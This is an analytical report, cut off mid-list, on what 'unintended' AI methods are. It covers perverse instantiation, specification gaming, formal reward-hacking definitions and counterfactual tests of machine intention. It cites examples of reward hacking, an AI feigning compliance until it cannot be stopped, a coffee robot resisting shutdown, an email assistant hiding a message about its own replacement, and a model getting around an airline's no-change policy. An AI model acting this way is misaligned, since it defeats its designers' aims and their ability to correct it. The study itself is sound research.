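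When Alice comes to a flower bed she planted, she steers round it. Her other plans rule out some options without her having to list them. If she hires a gardener, he knows what she has told him, what he can see and what gardeners generally know about flower beds. A search program may have only the specification. It will reject a route through the flowers only if something in the specification, or in what the program has learned, counts against that route.

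Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, used the planning theory to sketch a design for an artificial agent with limited resources. Such an agent has to find means to its ends, weigh competing options and let these two kinds of reasoning affect each other. Its own plans filter its options. When designers give a goal to a separate system, the system searches for options, but the designers' plans should filter them, whether or not the system has intentions.

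So leaving a step for someone else to decide differs from leaving it to decide later oneself. Designers who delegate keep their general intention, but they lose the protection their other plans would have given them if they had chosen the method themselves.

### If every method counts

In Bostrom's example, the programmers intended people to smile and left the method to the AI. If intending a goal includes intending whatever method is found, they intended to paralyse everyone's face into a grin. By the same reasoning, no method that reached its goal could ever be unintended. This view rightly counts Move 37 as intended, but it wrongly counts the grin as intended too. The view that nobody can intend a method while searching for it is wrong about Move 37 instead, because it counts both as unintended.

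A defender might say that paralysis did not achieve the programmers' real goal, since they wanted people to be happy and a smile was only a sign of that. This may be right about the grin, but a terrible method can also achieve exactly what someone wanted. Wooram Lee discusses someone who aims to save dying patients and can do so only by taking organs from a healthy person. In another of Lee's cases, a parent wants to get a child's favourite toy for her birthday, but it is out of stock and the only way to get one is to steal it. Suppose the parent, not knowing this, sends a friend to get the toy, and the friend steals it. The parent did not intend the theft, even though it got the child her toy.

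A better reply is that plans carry unstated limits. The parent intended to get the toy by some means within those limits. If L is the set of methods that a designer's plan leaves open, the designer's intention looks like this:

D intends that ∃m (m is in L ∧ the system reaches the goal by using m)

Bratman's filter explains how a plan can have unlisted limits. The programmers who asked for smiles also intended to talk to their families and give a presentation. They could not do either with their faces frozen in a grin, so paralysis was inconsistent with their existing plans, even if they had never considered it. As far as anyone knows, Move 37 did not interfere with anything DeepMind's team planned to do.

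This reply deals with the grin, but if it is right, intending a goal does not include intending whatever method is found. At most, it includes intending the methods that fit the designers' other commitments. The goal alone doesn't show which methods those are, so somebody has to work out what the unstated limits were.

The reply also does little to settle whether the team intended Move 37, because a filter removes some options and can still leave several open. If the wedding guest could take either of two evening flights, both fit everything they plan to do, and they do not yet intend to take either. Move 37 was likewise only one of many moves that the team's plans left open.

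The defender also cannot take the limits from morality. Kant held that people must never treat a person merely as a means, and that this rule limits every end anyone might have. Freezing people's faces to produce smiles plainly breaks the rule, whoever does it. But the rule would apply just as much to a programmer who cared only about the number of smiles and had no other plans that paralysis would upset. That programmer would be wrong to use the method, even though the plan left it open.

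## The view that unintended means contrary to what the designers meant

When people who work on AI safety call a method unintended, they usually mean that it breaks one of the plan's unstated limits and so conflicts with what the designers meant, whether or not anyone foresaw it. This meaning classifies the two opening cases correctly. The grin is unintended because it conflicts with what the programmers meant. Move 37 is not unintended, even if DeepMind's team did not intend it, because it did not conflict with anything they meant.

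### Perverse instantiation and specification gaming

Bostrom defines perverse instantiation as an AI meeting its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In one of his examples, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent grin. Wolf-Brenner adds two more cases. An AI could reduce deaths in childbirth by sterilising every man, or raise schoolchildren's grades by giving them the answers to the next test.

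Under this definition, a result can be unintended even if the designers foresaw it. A programmer who has read *Superintelligence* could foresee the frozen grin without meaning for it to happen. In Bostrom's next example, the programmers forbid the AI to interfere directly with facial muscles, so it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. According to the summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom thinks the AI might understand that nobody meant this. Its final goal would still be the one they had coded, so it would use its knowledge of what they meant only to achieve that goal, perhaps by pretending to comply until they could no longer stop it.

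Rujević's *From Croesus to Computers* (2024) describes perverse instantiation differently, as fulfilling a command in a way that is both unforeseen and harmful. This definition would exclude a grin the programmers foresaw and include an unforeseen harm they would have welcomed.

Researchers who train real systems more often use the term specification gaming. *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind article (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines it as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, designers wanted a simulated robot to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, measured when the robot was not touching the block. Instead of picking up the red block and placing it on the blue one, which is fairly difficult, the robot turned the red block upside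 down so that its bottom face was on top.

Krakovna and colleagues blame this on the specification rather than the learning algorithm. They write that with a correct specification, the same ingenuity produces welcome surprises such as Move 37. But they place the flipped block and Move 37 on a single spectrum, and admit that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them".

For the Lego block this seems too modest, since anyone can see that the red block is not on the blue one. Cases are harder to judge when the system does achieve the outcome. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish flawed rewards from environments that leave out a constraint, though they allow that the two overlap. In an early version of the hide-and-seek experiment, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away forever, holding it between themselves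 and the seekers. They achieved their goal of staying hidden, but the researchers had wanted strategies that a person playing the game might try, so they enclosed the area and penalised agents for leaving it. To judge a case like this, we need to know what the designers intended for the method as well as the outcome.

### Three tests of what the designers meant

Designers often haven't considered the method a system finds, so someone has to infer whether it goes against what they meant. One test is whether the method breaks a limit they held but didn't state. Another is what they would have said if told about the method beforehand. A third is whether they endorse the method when they see the result.

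The grin and the flipped block fail all three tests, but the tests give different results for a case that the physicist Mario Krenn described to Dharna and colleagues. Krenn had written a program to search for experiments that produce entangled light, in which measurements on separate photons are linked. He allowed it two crystals and enough resources to make two pairs of photons. Each pair could be entangled in three dimensions, roughly as if both photons were red, both green or both blue. Krenn therefore took 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions to be the maximum.

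A week later the program had found a ten-dimensional state. After several days of discussion, Krenn and his supervisor Anton Zeilinger worked out how. The program had arranged the equipment so that the photons all came from either the first crystal or the second, with both possibilities in superposition. This gave the photons another property that could be entangled, the crystal they came from. A group of physicists had invented a similar technique in the early 1990s, but Krenn did not know of it.

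If asked beforehand about a ten-dimensional result, Krenn would presumably have said that it was impossible and that the program must have a bug. Once he understood the result, he endorsed it and published a paper on it. He had limited the program's equipment to two crystals, and it used no more than that. What he calls "the limit that I imposed", which he says the program overcame, was his prediction that two crystals could produce at most nine dimensions. So the method passes the tests of unstated limits and later endorsement, but it would have failed the test of asking him beforehand.

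The question could have included more information. Krenn would surely have said yes if it had mentioned that the physics was sound. The same goes for Move 37, a shoulder hit on the fifth line. AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, says that Go players learn to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. A strong player who was told about the move in advance might well have advised against it, but not if they were also told that it would win the game. But the more information the question includes, the closer it comes to showing designers the result.

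Endorsement has its own problems, since people can endorse a behavior they have misperceived. In an experiment that Krakovna and colleagues describe, people judged from video whether a simulated robot hand had grasped an object. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. The judges approved, but they would not have if they had seen the hand from the side.

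Full information does not always solve this. Bostrom also imagines an AI that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. Those people might endorse the result even if they knew exactly how the AI achieved it. Krakovna and colleagues give the milder example of a traffic system that nudges drivers towards destinations that are easier to reach. An endorsement produced by the method itself is poor evidence of what anyone meant beforehand.

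People can also change their minds. A parent who learns that a friend stole the birthday toy may decide to keep it after seeing how happy the child is, but her decision does not show that what she meant when she sent the friend out included theft.

The test of unstated limits avoids this problem because it concerns what the designers were committed to when they started the system. But it has to separate limits from mere assumptions. Krakovna and colleagues note that many assumptions behind a specification are details that never occurred to the designer. According to Dharna and colleagues, researchers also tend to assume that a system will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they do not write down constraints that people would respect anyway.

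One team studying simulated humanoid robots removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot's torso drops too low. They wanted to find as many ways of moving as possible, and sorted them by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't move without using its feet, but it fell over and slid forward on its hips with its feet barely touching the floor. Dharna and colleagues list this as a case of reward hacking (also called specification gaming). But the team had only assumed that the robot would use its feet. They were looking for variety and had removed the rule that kept it upright, so it is hard to see what limit the sliding broke. Engineers building a robot to carry trays would have intended it to stay upright, so they would have changed the robot if it slid like this, but this team only had to correct its assumption about how the robot could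 move.

The designers' unstated limits are therefore the best account of what they meant. What they would have said beforehand and what they endorse afterwards are evidence of those limits, but either can be misleading.

### The sandwich and the apples

In Wolf-Brenner's sandwich example, the tests all give the same result. The vegetarian already objected to eating meat, would have said so if asked, and will not be pleased to see the ham, so the sandwich is contrary to what they meant. Wolf-Brenner nevertheless doubts that the maker violated the vegetarian's intentions. The maker's ignorance is a good reason to withhold blame, but it does not change what the vegetarian meant.

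Paul Christiano's 2018 definition of alignment helps distinguish these points. Under this definition, an AI is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. Suppose an AI thinks its operator likes apples and goes to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts the AI as aligned because he reads the definition *de dicto*, and the AI is trying to do "what the operator wants" under that description. On a *de re* reading, the AI would not be aligned, because it is trying to buy apples and the operator does not want apples. This is the same distinction as the one between general and specific intention, applied to the AI's aims instead of the designers'.

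The sandwich-maker and the AI that buys apples are both trying to do what someone wants, and both get it wrong because they don't know enough. Bostrom's AI that plays along with its programmers does what they want for a while, but it is not trying to do so for its own sake. So we can't tell whether a system was working for or against its designers just from whether its method fits what they meant.

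In Christiano's account, an aligned AI would also sometimes ask the operator, depending on how sure it is about the apples, how much the choice matters and how annoying the question would be. But he concedes that "what the operator wants" is even harder to pin down than "trying". His definition assumes that there is something the operator wants, which is not always true.

### When there is no single thing that they meant

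Petersen points out that even "maximise paperclips" is badly underspecified. It does not settle whether staples count, or C-clamps, or clips 20 nanometres long that could never hold paper. A factory owner who gave a system this goal probably meant, without saying so, that the clips must be able to hold paper, but may have had no view either way about C-clamps. Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between working out what one's end really is and choosing a means to a vaguer end. If that is correct, an owner who sees a warehouse full of C-clamps and says "that's not what I meant" may be deciding what the goal is, even though the owner seems to be reporting what it was all along. If so, the C-clamps were neither included in what the owner meant nor contrary to it before that decision.

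In other cases, more than one person's intentions could determine what counts as unintended. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) say that a model games its specification when its action scores highly but "is unintended by a model's developers or users". In one of their tests, an email assistant tells a user which emails to read and which to ignore, and a colleague emails the user to recommend a better assistant. The researchers count it as gaming if the model hides this email more often than a similar one about replacing a different program. The user would object to this, but a developer that mainly wanted to keep its customers might not.

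If "or" requires only one objection, the definition also covers a high-scoring refusal that the developer wants and the user does not. If both have to object, the definition would not cover the email assistant's behaviour, because the company approves of it. Dharna and colleagues say that somebody has to choose whose preferences should govern a system's behaviour, and that this is not purely a technical problem.

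In a test of Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's earlier models, the benchmark and Anthropic judged the same unforeseen method differently. The model was playing a customer-service agent for an airline whose policy did not allow changes to a customer's ticket. It upgraded the customer's cabin, which the policy allowed, and then changed the flight, which the policy allowed for the new cabin. The benchmark scored this as a failure because its rubric required a refusal. Anthropic's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.5*, called the method "unanticipated" and praised it as creative problem solving. It added that in other contexts, finding ways around intended constraints could count as reward hacking. When Anthropic reworded the policy to say that it was meant to prevent any path to a change, the model stopped using the method.

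An airline might have such a rule because it wants no changes at all, or because it wants customers to pay for an upgrade before making changes. The model's method is contrary to the first purpose but fits the second. Because the airline existed only in the test, there is no one to ask which purpose the rule had.

The same loophole can also be a success in one project and a failure in another. Krakovna and colleagues say that when researchers use Atari games to compare learning algorithms, it doesn't matter whether an agent wins points through a loophole. It may even be a good sign, since the algorithm has found a new way to achieve the objective. But for someone who wants the blocks stacked, a loophole that leaves them unstacked is a failure.

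The same designers can have two aims. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell set an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. They withheld the capacitors that such a circuit would normally need because they wanted to see whether the search could exploit physical properties that engineers usually leave out of their models. The search produced a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The circuit was a poor oscillator but an excellent result for their experiment. Whether it was what they meant therefore depends on whether the question is about their aim of designing an oscillator or their aim of testing what the search could exploit.

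Designers can state in advance whether they want a model to use exploits. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes training runs with different instructions about the same exploits. One version asks the model to hack whenever it can, since this helps to test the training environments, and calls hacking "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Another calls the exploits undesirable. Using an exploit goes against the second instruction but not the first, even if the code and the score are identical.

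### Replacing intention with value

Several researchers have tried to define reward hacking without referring to anyone's intentions, by comparing two scores. The *proxy reward* is the one the system learns from, and the *true reward* measures how good its behaviour really is. For a policy π, J(π) is the expected total reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy score and lower the true one. That is, there are two policies, π and π′, such that:

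J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In their example, a robot cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is one point for each clean room, but the proxy gives a point only for a clean attic. This report adds the last two rows below, which describe a human cleaner.

| Routine | Proxy score per day | True score per day |
|---|---|---|
| Robot cleans the attic only | 1 | 1 |
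| Robot cleans the bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Human cleans all three rooms every other day | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Human cleans all three rooms one day in four | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If a robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic, its proxy score rises from 0 to 1 while its true score falls from 2 to 1, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom is safer. As long as the robot follows a fixed list of rooms, changing the list can't raise that proxy score while lowering the true score.

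But the proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic on 60% of days and doing nothing on the others earns 0.6 on both scores. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true score. The proxy therefore ranks the first routine higher, although its true score is lower. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every policy is available, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

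The proof is short when a system can pick a policy at random at the start and then follow it. Suppose the proxy is unhackable and neither reward treats all policies alike. Then one policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. By each reward, any other policy is worth the same as some gamble between these two. If a policy is worth the same as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best policy by the proxy, but a 50% chance by the true reward, then a gamble with a 40% chance is better than that policy by the proxy but worse by the true reward. That would make the proxy hackable, so the percentages must match for every policy, and the two rewards must rank all policies the same way.

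Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts behaviour that training is unlikely to produce. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. A proxy can also be hackable without any hacking taking place. The definition applies to a pair of rewards, so it cannot be used to classify a particular method as unintended.

The definition given by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, does apply to particular policies. They start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human behaviour, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy:

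J_true(π) < J_true(π_ref)

One of their tests simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward falls as total commuting time rises. The optimised cars block the motorway on-ramps, so motorway traffic flows freely while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely. The true reward is about −2,280 when the self-driving cars imitate human drivers and about −57,380 after optimisation.

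Whether the robot that cleans only the attic counts as a reward hacker depends on the reference policy. Suppose the reference is a human who cleans everything every other day. The proxy qualifies because it rises and falls with the true reward under that routine, and the robot is a reward hacker because it earns 1 point a day against the human's 1.5. If the reference is instead a human who cleans one day in four and earns 0.75, the robot is not reward hacking, even though its method and what the householder wanted are the same as before.

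Later work has not settled on one definition. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) both use Laidlaw and colleagues' version. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as occurring when, in some situation, an action's proxy reward is far above its true reward. Under that definition, the cleaning robot could never hack its proxy, because a score for the attic alone cannot exceed a score for all three rooms.

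Other recent definitions still refer to intention. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer for someone, defines unintended behaviour as unsafe behaviour that deviates from the user's intentions. The definition also requires coordinated action towards a harmful outcome and excludes ordinary mistakes. "Unintended" therefore means that the user did not intend the harm, though the agent may pursue it deliberately.

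### Where the true reward comes from

The formal definitions are useful even if they don't capture what "unintended" means. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising a policy for straying from the reference policy can guarantee that it does no worse than the reference, as long as the proxy improves enough to outweigh the penalty. In the traffic simulation, their best version of this penalty achieved a true score of about −1,150, roughly half the human-like drivers' loss.

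However, none of these definitions specifies the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues describe it as underlying the designer's intent, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* treats it as hidden from the agent. Applying the definitions to a real case requires working out what the designer cared about, which brings back the earlier difficulties. If the factory owner has no view about C-clamps, they have no true reward yet. If the user and the developer disagree about the email, there are two true rewards. The true reward for the same exploit also differs depending on whether developers have invited or forbidden it.

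Putting everything on one scale can also easily hide an absolute limit. Suppose the parent's true reward gives 10 points for getting the toy and takes away 5 for stealing it. A friend who steals the toy scores 5, and one who comes home with nothing scores 0. If coming home with nothing was the reference policy, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition would not count the theft as hacking. If the parent would never have accepted theft, the penalty must be larger than anything the toy could be worth. But choosing that penalty requires already knowing that the parent ruled out theft, and the scores were supposed to make that question unnecessary.

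Laidlaw and colleagues encountered a version of this problem in their experiments on language models. Developers often train these models with a reward model, a second system that learns to predict which answers people prefer. The team used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. They did not train a language model directly on the larger one because they found that, with enough optimisation, it could be hacked too. It could be hacked only if it failed to capture some further standard, even though it served as the "true" reward.

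## The view that the AI intends the method it selects

The Lego-stacking robot turned the red block upside down because this earned the reward, though its designers did not intend it to do so. That explanation looks like an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", which suggests that the robot flipped the block intentionally.

On this view, whether an AI acts intentionally depends only on the system. What its designers foresaw or meant is irrelevant, just as the vegetarian's wishes were irrelevant to whether the sandwich-maker used ham intentionally. AlphaGo played Move 37 intentionally because it selected the move as the most likely to win. Bostrom's AI would freeze people's faces intentionally because doing so would achieve its goal of making them smile. The view therefore can't explain why one of these is a success and the other a failure, but it can distinguish what a system does for the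 sake of its goal from side effects.

This view requires an exact test of whether a system chose a method because it served the goal. Most proposed tests depend on what the system would do if circumstances were different. Philosophers who deny that machines can intend anything will not accept these as tests of intention, but the tests give definite results that anyone can compare with ordinary judgments.

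### What if the outcome were certain anyway?

Ward and colleagues say, roughly, that an agent acts with the intention of causing an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been certain to cause the same outcome. In one of their examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want the fire, so he intends to collect the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. In her check on the man at the pump, Anscombe supposes that the chosen action would not have the result, whereas Ward and colleagues suppose that a different action would.

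The exact definition uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The model contains the agent's decision, variables that describe the world, and a utility, which measures how well things go for the agent. Each variable depends on the variables that point to it and on chance. A *setting* specifies how every chance factor turns out. The setting and the agent's policy together determine everything else in the model.

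Suppose a robot has one attempt at raising the bottom face of a red block. It can stack the red block on a blue one, flip the red block over, or wait. It scores 1 if the face ends up high and 0 if it does not. Stacking works 60% of the time, flipping works 90% of the time, and waiting never works. If the two success rates are independent, there are four settings, with these probabilities:

| | Flipping would work | Flipping would fail |
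|---|---|---|
| **Stacking would work** | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| **Stacking would fail** | 0.36 | 0.04 |

A successful flip also scratches the table, and flipping always leaves the blue block bare, but neither affects the score. The robot flips because 0.9 is more than 0.6.

Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ another policy it could have followed. Choose some variables, Y, and some settings, W. Now suppose that in those settings the variables in Y take the values they have under π, whatever the agent does. The agent intentionally causes those outcomes in those settings if

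E(utility under π) ≤ E(utility under π̂, with Y fixed as under π in W)

and no smaller choice of variables or settings would be enough. E stands for the expected, or average, value.

The other policy is waiting, which normally scores 0. If the face were certain to be high in every setting where flipping works, waiting would score 0.9, the same as flipping, so the robot intends the high face. It also intends the block to be upside down, since an upside-down block has a high bottom face and the calculation is the same. The test therefore counts both the end and the means as intended. Guaranteeing a scratch or a bare blue block would not raise the score for waiting, so both are side effects. By this test, the robot did not intend the outcome the designers would complain about most, which is that the red block is not on the blue one.

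Y can contain several variables because people often act for more than one reason. Ward and colleagues describe a donor who wants to help people, look good to her friends and save tax, and who would keep the money if she could get only one of these benefits. She intends all three benefits. She doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter, because the smallest set of outcomes that would make her keep the money doesn't include it.

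### Influence and causation

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an *actual cause* of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. In their proof, this means that the outcome occurs and would not have occurred if the agent had followed the alternative policy. An agent therefore never intentionally causes an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

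They also prove that an intended outcome must lie on a path of arrows from the decision to the utility. Conversely, if a diagram contains such a path, some choice of probabilities and utilities would make the agent intend an outcome on it. No arrow leads from the scratch to the robot's score, so the diagram alone is enough to show that the robot did not intend the scratch. A path does run through the blue block, because having the red block on top of it is one way to score. We therefore need the probabilities and utilities to show that leaving the blue block bare was a side effect.

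The result matters to people who work on AI safety because an earlier definition of instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else, has the same path condition. In another of the paper's examples, a robot has to fetch coffee. If fetching it requires getting beans, running the espresso machine and resisting anyone who tries to switch the robot off, then the robot intends all of these, although its designers asked only for coffee.

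### Trying the test on trained systems

A trained system's model of the world is hard to determine, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test. Researchers fix an outcome and see whether the system's behaviour changes. If it does, and fixing a smaller set of outcomes would not have changed it, the system behaviourally intended the outcome. The two versions agree when the system always responds to a change in its environment with the best available policy, and departs from the alternative policy only for a strict gain.

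Ward and colleagues apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player avoids obstacles to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still headed for the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end in the same situation. By the behavioural test, only the second agent intended to get the coin. The first had collected coins throughout training, so its designers could easily have supposed that it was trying to get them. Ward and colleagues note that a full test would check every minimal set of outcomes, which is not feasible. Strictly, their result shows only that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason on its own for the first agent's policy.

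They also tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. A user who might be having a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to get emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This is evidence that it had intended the user to get help. In another trial, they told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It gave hints until the user said the word, and kept giving them if the user said "apple" instead. When they added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", and asked GPT-4 to write out its reasoning, it wrote that it first needed the user to say "monkey". Once the user had said that, it moved on to "banana". By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "monkey" as a means of getting them to say "banana".

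The result of one trial was harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Its behaviour changed when the outcome was already guaranteed, so according to the test, it had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues give two possible explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case the test is wrong. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the name led it to put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness, in which case the test may be right.

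Either way, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome and also gave GPT-4 new information. The same could be true of the ambulance. A designer of a simulated robot can fix one variable and leave the others alone, but this is hard to do with a sentence.

### Intending to affect something and intending to bring it about

Ward and colleagues built on a definition from *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) that covers actions as well as outcomes. Under this definition, an agent intends an action if it had at least one alternative and none of its options had a higher expected utility. Flipping meets both conditions, so the robot intends the method itself as well as its results.

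The definition for outcomes has two steps. The agent intends to *affect* a variable if some alternative action would be at least as good as the chosen one once the variable was fixed, in every setting at once, at the value the chosen action would give it. As in the later definition, the variable can belong to a larger set, as long as the set contains nothing unnecessary. The agent intends to *bring about* a particular value if it intends to affect the variable and that value is the best of those it thinks possible. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner need the second step for cases like a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky cancer operation. The surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

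In the block example, this gives the same answers as the later definition. The robot intends to bring about the high face and the upside-down block, but not the scratch or the bare blue block.

The two definitions give different results when the best possible outcome is outside the agent's control. Suppose that in one attempt in a hundred, a passing technician puts the red block on a shelf, which earns the robot 2 points. The shelf is now the best height the block can reach, so on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition the robot intends the block to be on the shelf, not at the height that flipping gives it. Ward and colleagues raise this objection with the example of a video app whose best outcome is for the user to fall asleep with it running. Their own definition avoids the problem because nothing the robot does makes the technician come.

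But both definitions have another problem, because they require the smallest set of outcomes. In an example that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss, a student loses 1 unit of utility by studying. Studying brings good grades, worth 10, and the grades bring a job, also worth 10. If she were certain to get good grades without studying, she would also get the job and would have no reason to study. The smallest set therefore contains only the grades, which implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner repair this by adding a separate variable for the sense of accomplishment that grades give her. The definition then correctly implies that she intends to get the job, but only because they changed the model to produce that answer.

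### Definitions drawn from criminal law

Neither definition counts a side effect as intended, however certain it is. Ashton (2021) objects to this in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, using the case of a plane owner who plants a bomb on the plane to collect the insurance. The owner does not want to kill the passengers and crew, and would plant the bomb even if they would all survive, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition does not count their deaths as intended. In criminal law, results like this fall under *oblique intent*, which Ashton has adapted for algorithms, along with direct and ulterior intent.

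An algorithm directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, can foresee that its action might cause it, and aims at it. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to hit. For algorithms whose aims no one can identify directly, the last condition becomes whether the algorithm would choose a different action if this one could not produce the result. This is close to Anscombe's check. If flipping could not raise the bottom face, the robot would stack, so it directly intends the bottom face to be high.

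Necessary means to a directly intended result also count as directly intended. Taken literally, this rule excludes the upside-down block, which is necessary only if the robot flips the block, since stacking would also produce a high face. The direct test still counts the upside-down block as directly intended, because the robot would choose to stack if flipping could not turn the block over.

An algorithm obliquely intends a side effect that it regards as almost certain to follow from its action, or almost certain to follow if it achieves its aim. The scratch qualifies because every successful flip makes one, even though one flip in ten fails and leaves no mark. The bare blue block also qualifies. These definitions therefore separate means from side effects, but the robot still obliquely intends the outcome that the designers mainly complain about. The definitions make an exception for an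 agent that is trying to prevent the side effect. A robotic surgeon may operate on a patient who is almost certain to die, but if it aims to save the patient, it does not obliquely intend the death.

An algorithm has ulterior intent if it can foresee a situation in which it would intend a result, and is already committed to acting that way if the situation arises. Suppose a robot's fixed policy is to stack when the blue block is within reach and to flip when it is not. If the robot can foresee both situations, then even before it sees any blocks, it has an ulterior intention to flip if the blue block is out of reach. AlphaGo probably had no ulterior intention to play Move 37 when the match began, because it had not foreseen the position in which it would play that move.

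### Degrees of intention

The definitions so far count an outcome as either intended or not, with no degrees, and they work best for agents that choose their best option. Suppose the robot stacks even though flipping is better in its own model. If flipping is the alternative, it already beats stacking by 0.9 to 0.6 with no outcome guaranteed. The smallest set of outcomes that needs guaranteeing is then empty, so by these definitions the robot intends nothing. This is a problem because someone who pursues a goal badly is still pursuing it.

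Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, gives three reasons why an agent might not follow the best policy for one of its goals. Its training may have stopped too early, it may be balancing this goal against others, or it may have trained in an environment that differs from the real one. Cano Córdoba therefore measures intention by degree, using three probabilities of reaching a goal: P_max with the best policy, P_min with the worst, and P_π with the agent's own.

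- Agency = P_max − P_min
- Intention quotient = (P_π − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency measures how much difference the agent could make, and so how strongly its behaviour can count as evidence. For the high face, P_max is 0.9 and P_min is 0, so agency is 0.9. A robot that always flips has an intention quotient of 1. One that always stacks has a quotient of 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67. One that chooses between the two by coin toss succeeds 75% of the time, so its quotient is about 0.83.

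For the robot that always flips, the various definitions give these answers:

| Result of flipping | Ends and means only: both outcome tests | Legal definitions | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom face high | Intended | Directly intended | 1 |
| Red block upside down | Intended | Directly intended | 1 |
| Table scratched | Not intended | Obliquely intended | 1 |
| Blue block bare | Not intended | Obliquely intended | 1 |

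The quotient does not separate means from side effects. No policy scratches the table more often than flipping does, so flipping gets a quotient of 1 for scratching it. A robot that waited would also get a quotient of 1 for leaving the blue block bare. Cano Córdoba allows that a high value in a single situation may have another explanation, and treats the quotient only as evidence of intention. A table with a mat on one half would provide better evidence about the scratch, because the robot could flip the block there without scratching anything. If it flipped the block without favouring either half, its quotient for scratching would fall towards the middle.

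The thesis does average the quotient over a sequence of situations, giving more weight to those in which the agent has more agency. An earlier paper by Cano Córdoba and co-authors, *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), did the same. If the agency is too low or the quotient is neither high nor low, the method adds variations on the original events. In the main experiment, a simulated car hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. The car's average quotient for hitting the pedestrian was 0.73, but its agency was only 0.18, so it could have done little to change what happened. Cano Córdoba then varied the slipperiness, the visibility and the pedestrian's caution. With 20 variations added, the quotient was 0.84 and agency reached 0.50, the threshold for drawing a conclusion.

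| Driver | Sequences examined | Intention quotient | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed to hit the pedestrian if it could | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 |
| Ignored the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

This comparison, from a separate run, matches how Cano Córdoba designed the three drivers. The reckless driver's quotient stayed between the thresholds of 0.25 and 0.75 even after 100 sequences, which seems right for a driver that was neither trying to hit anyone nor trying to avoid it. But the comparison covers only three hand-built drivers in one scene, and nobody has yet checked whether people's judgments of intention follow the quotient.

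Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, also treat intention as a matter of degree, but they do without goals almost entirely. Drawing on neuroscience, they propose five measures based on information theory, which quantifies how much one thing tells us about another. An action is more intentional to the extent that:

- it was hard to predict from the circumstances, so there were real alternatives;
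- the agent took it despite cues that made it less likely;
- the agent's earlier actions help to predict it;
- no single event in the environment predicts it;
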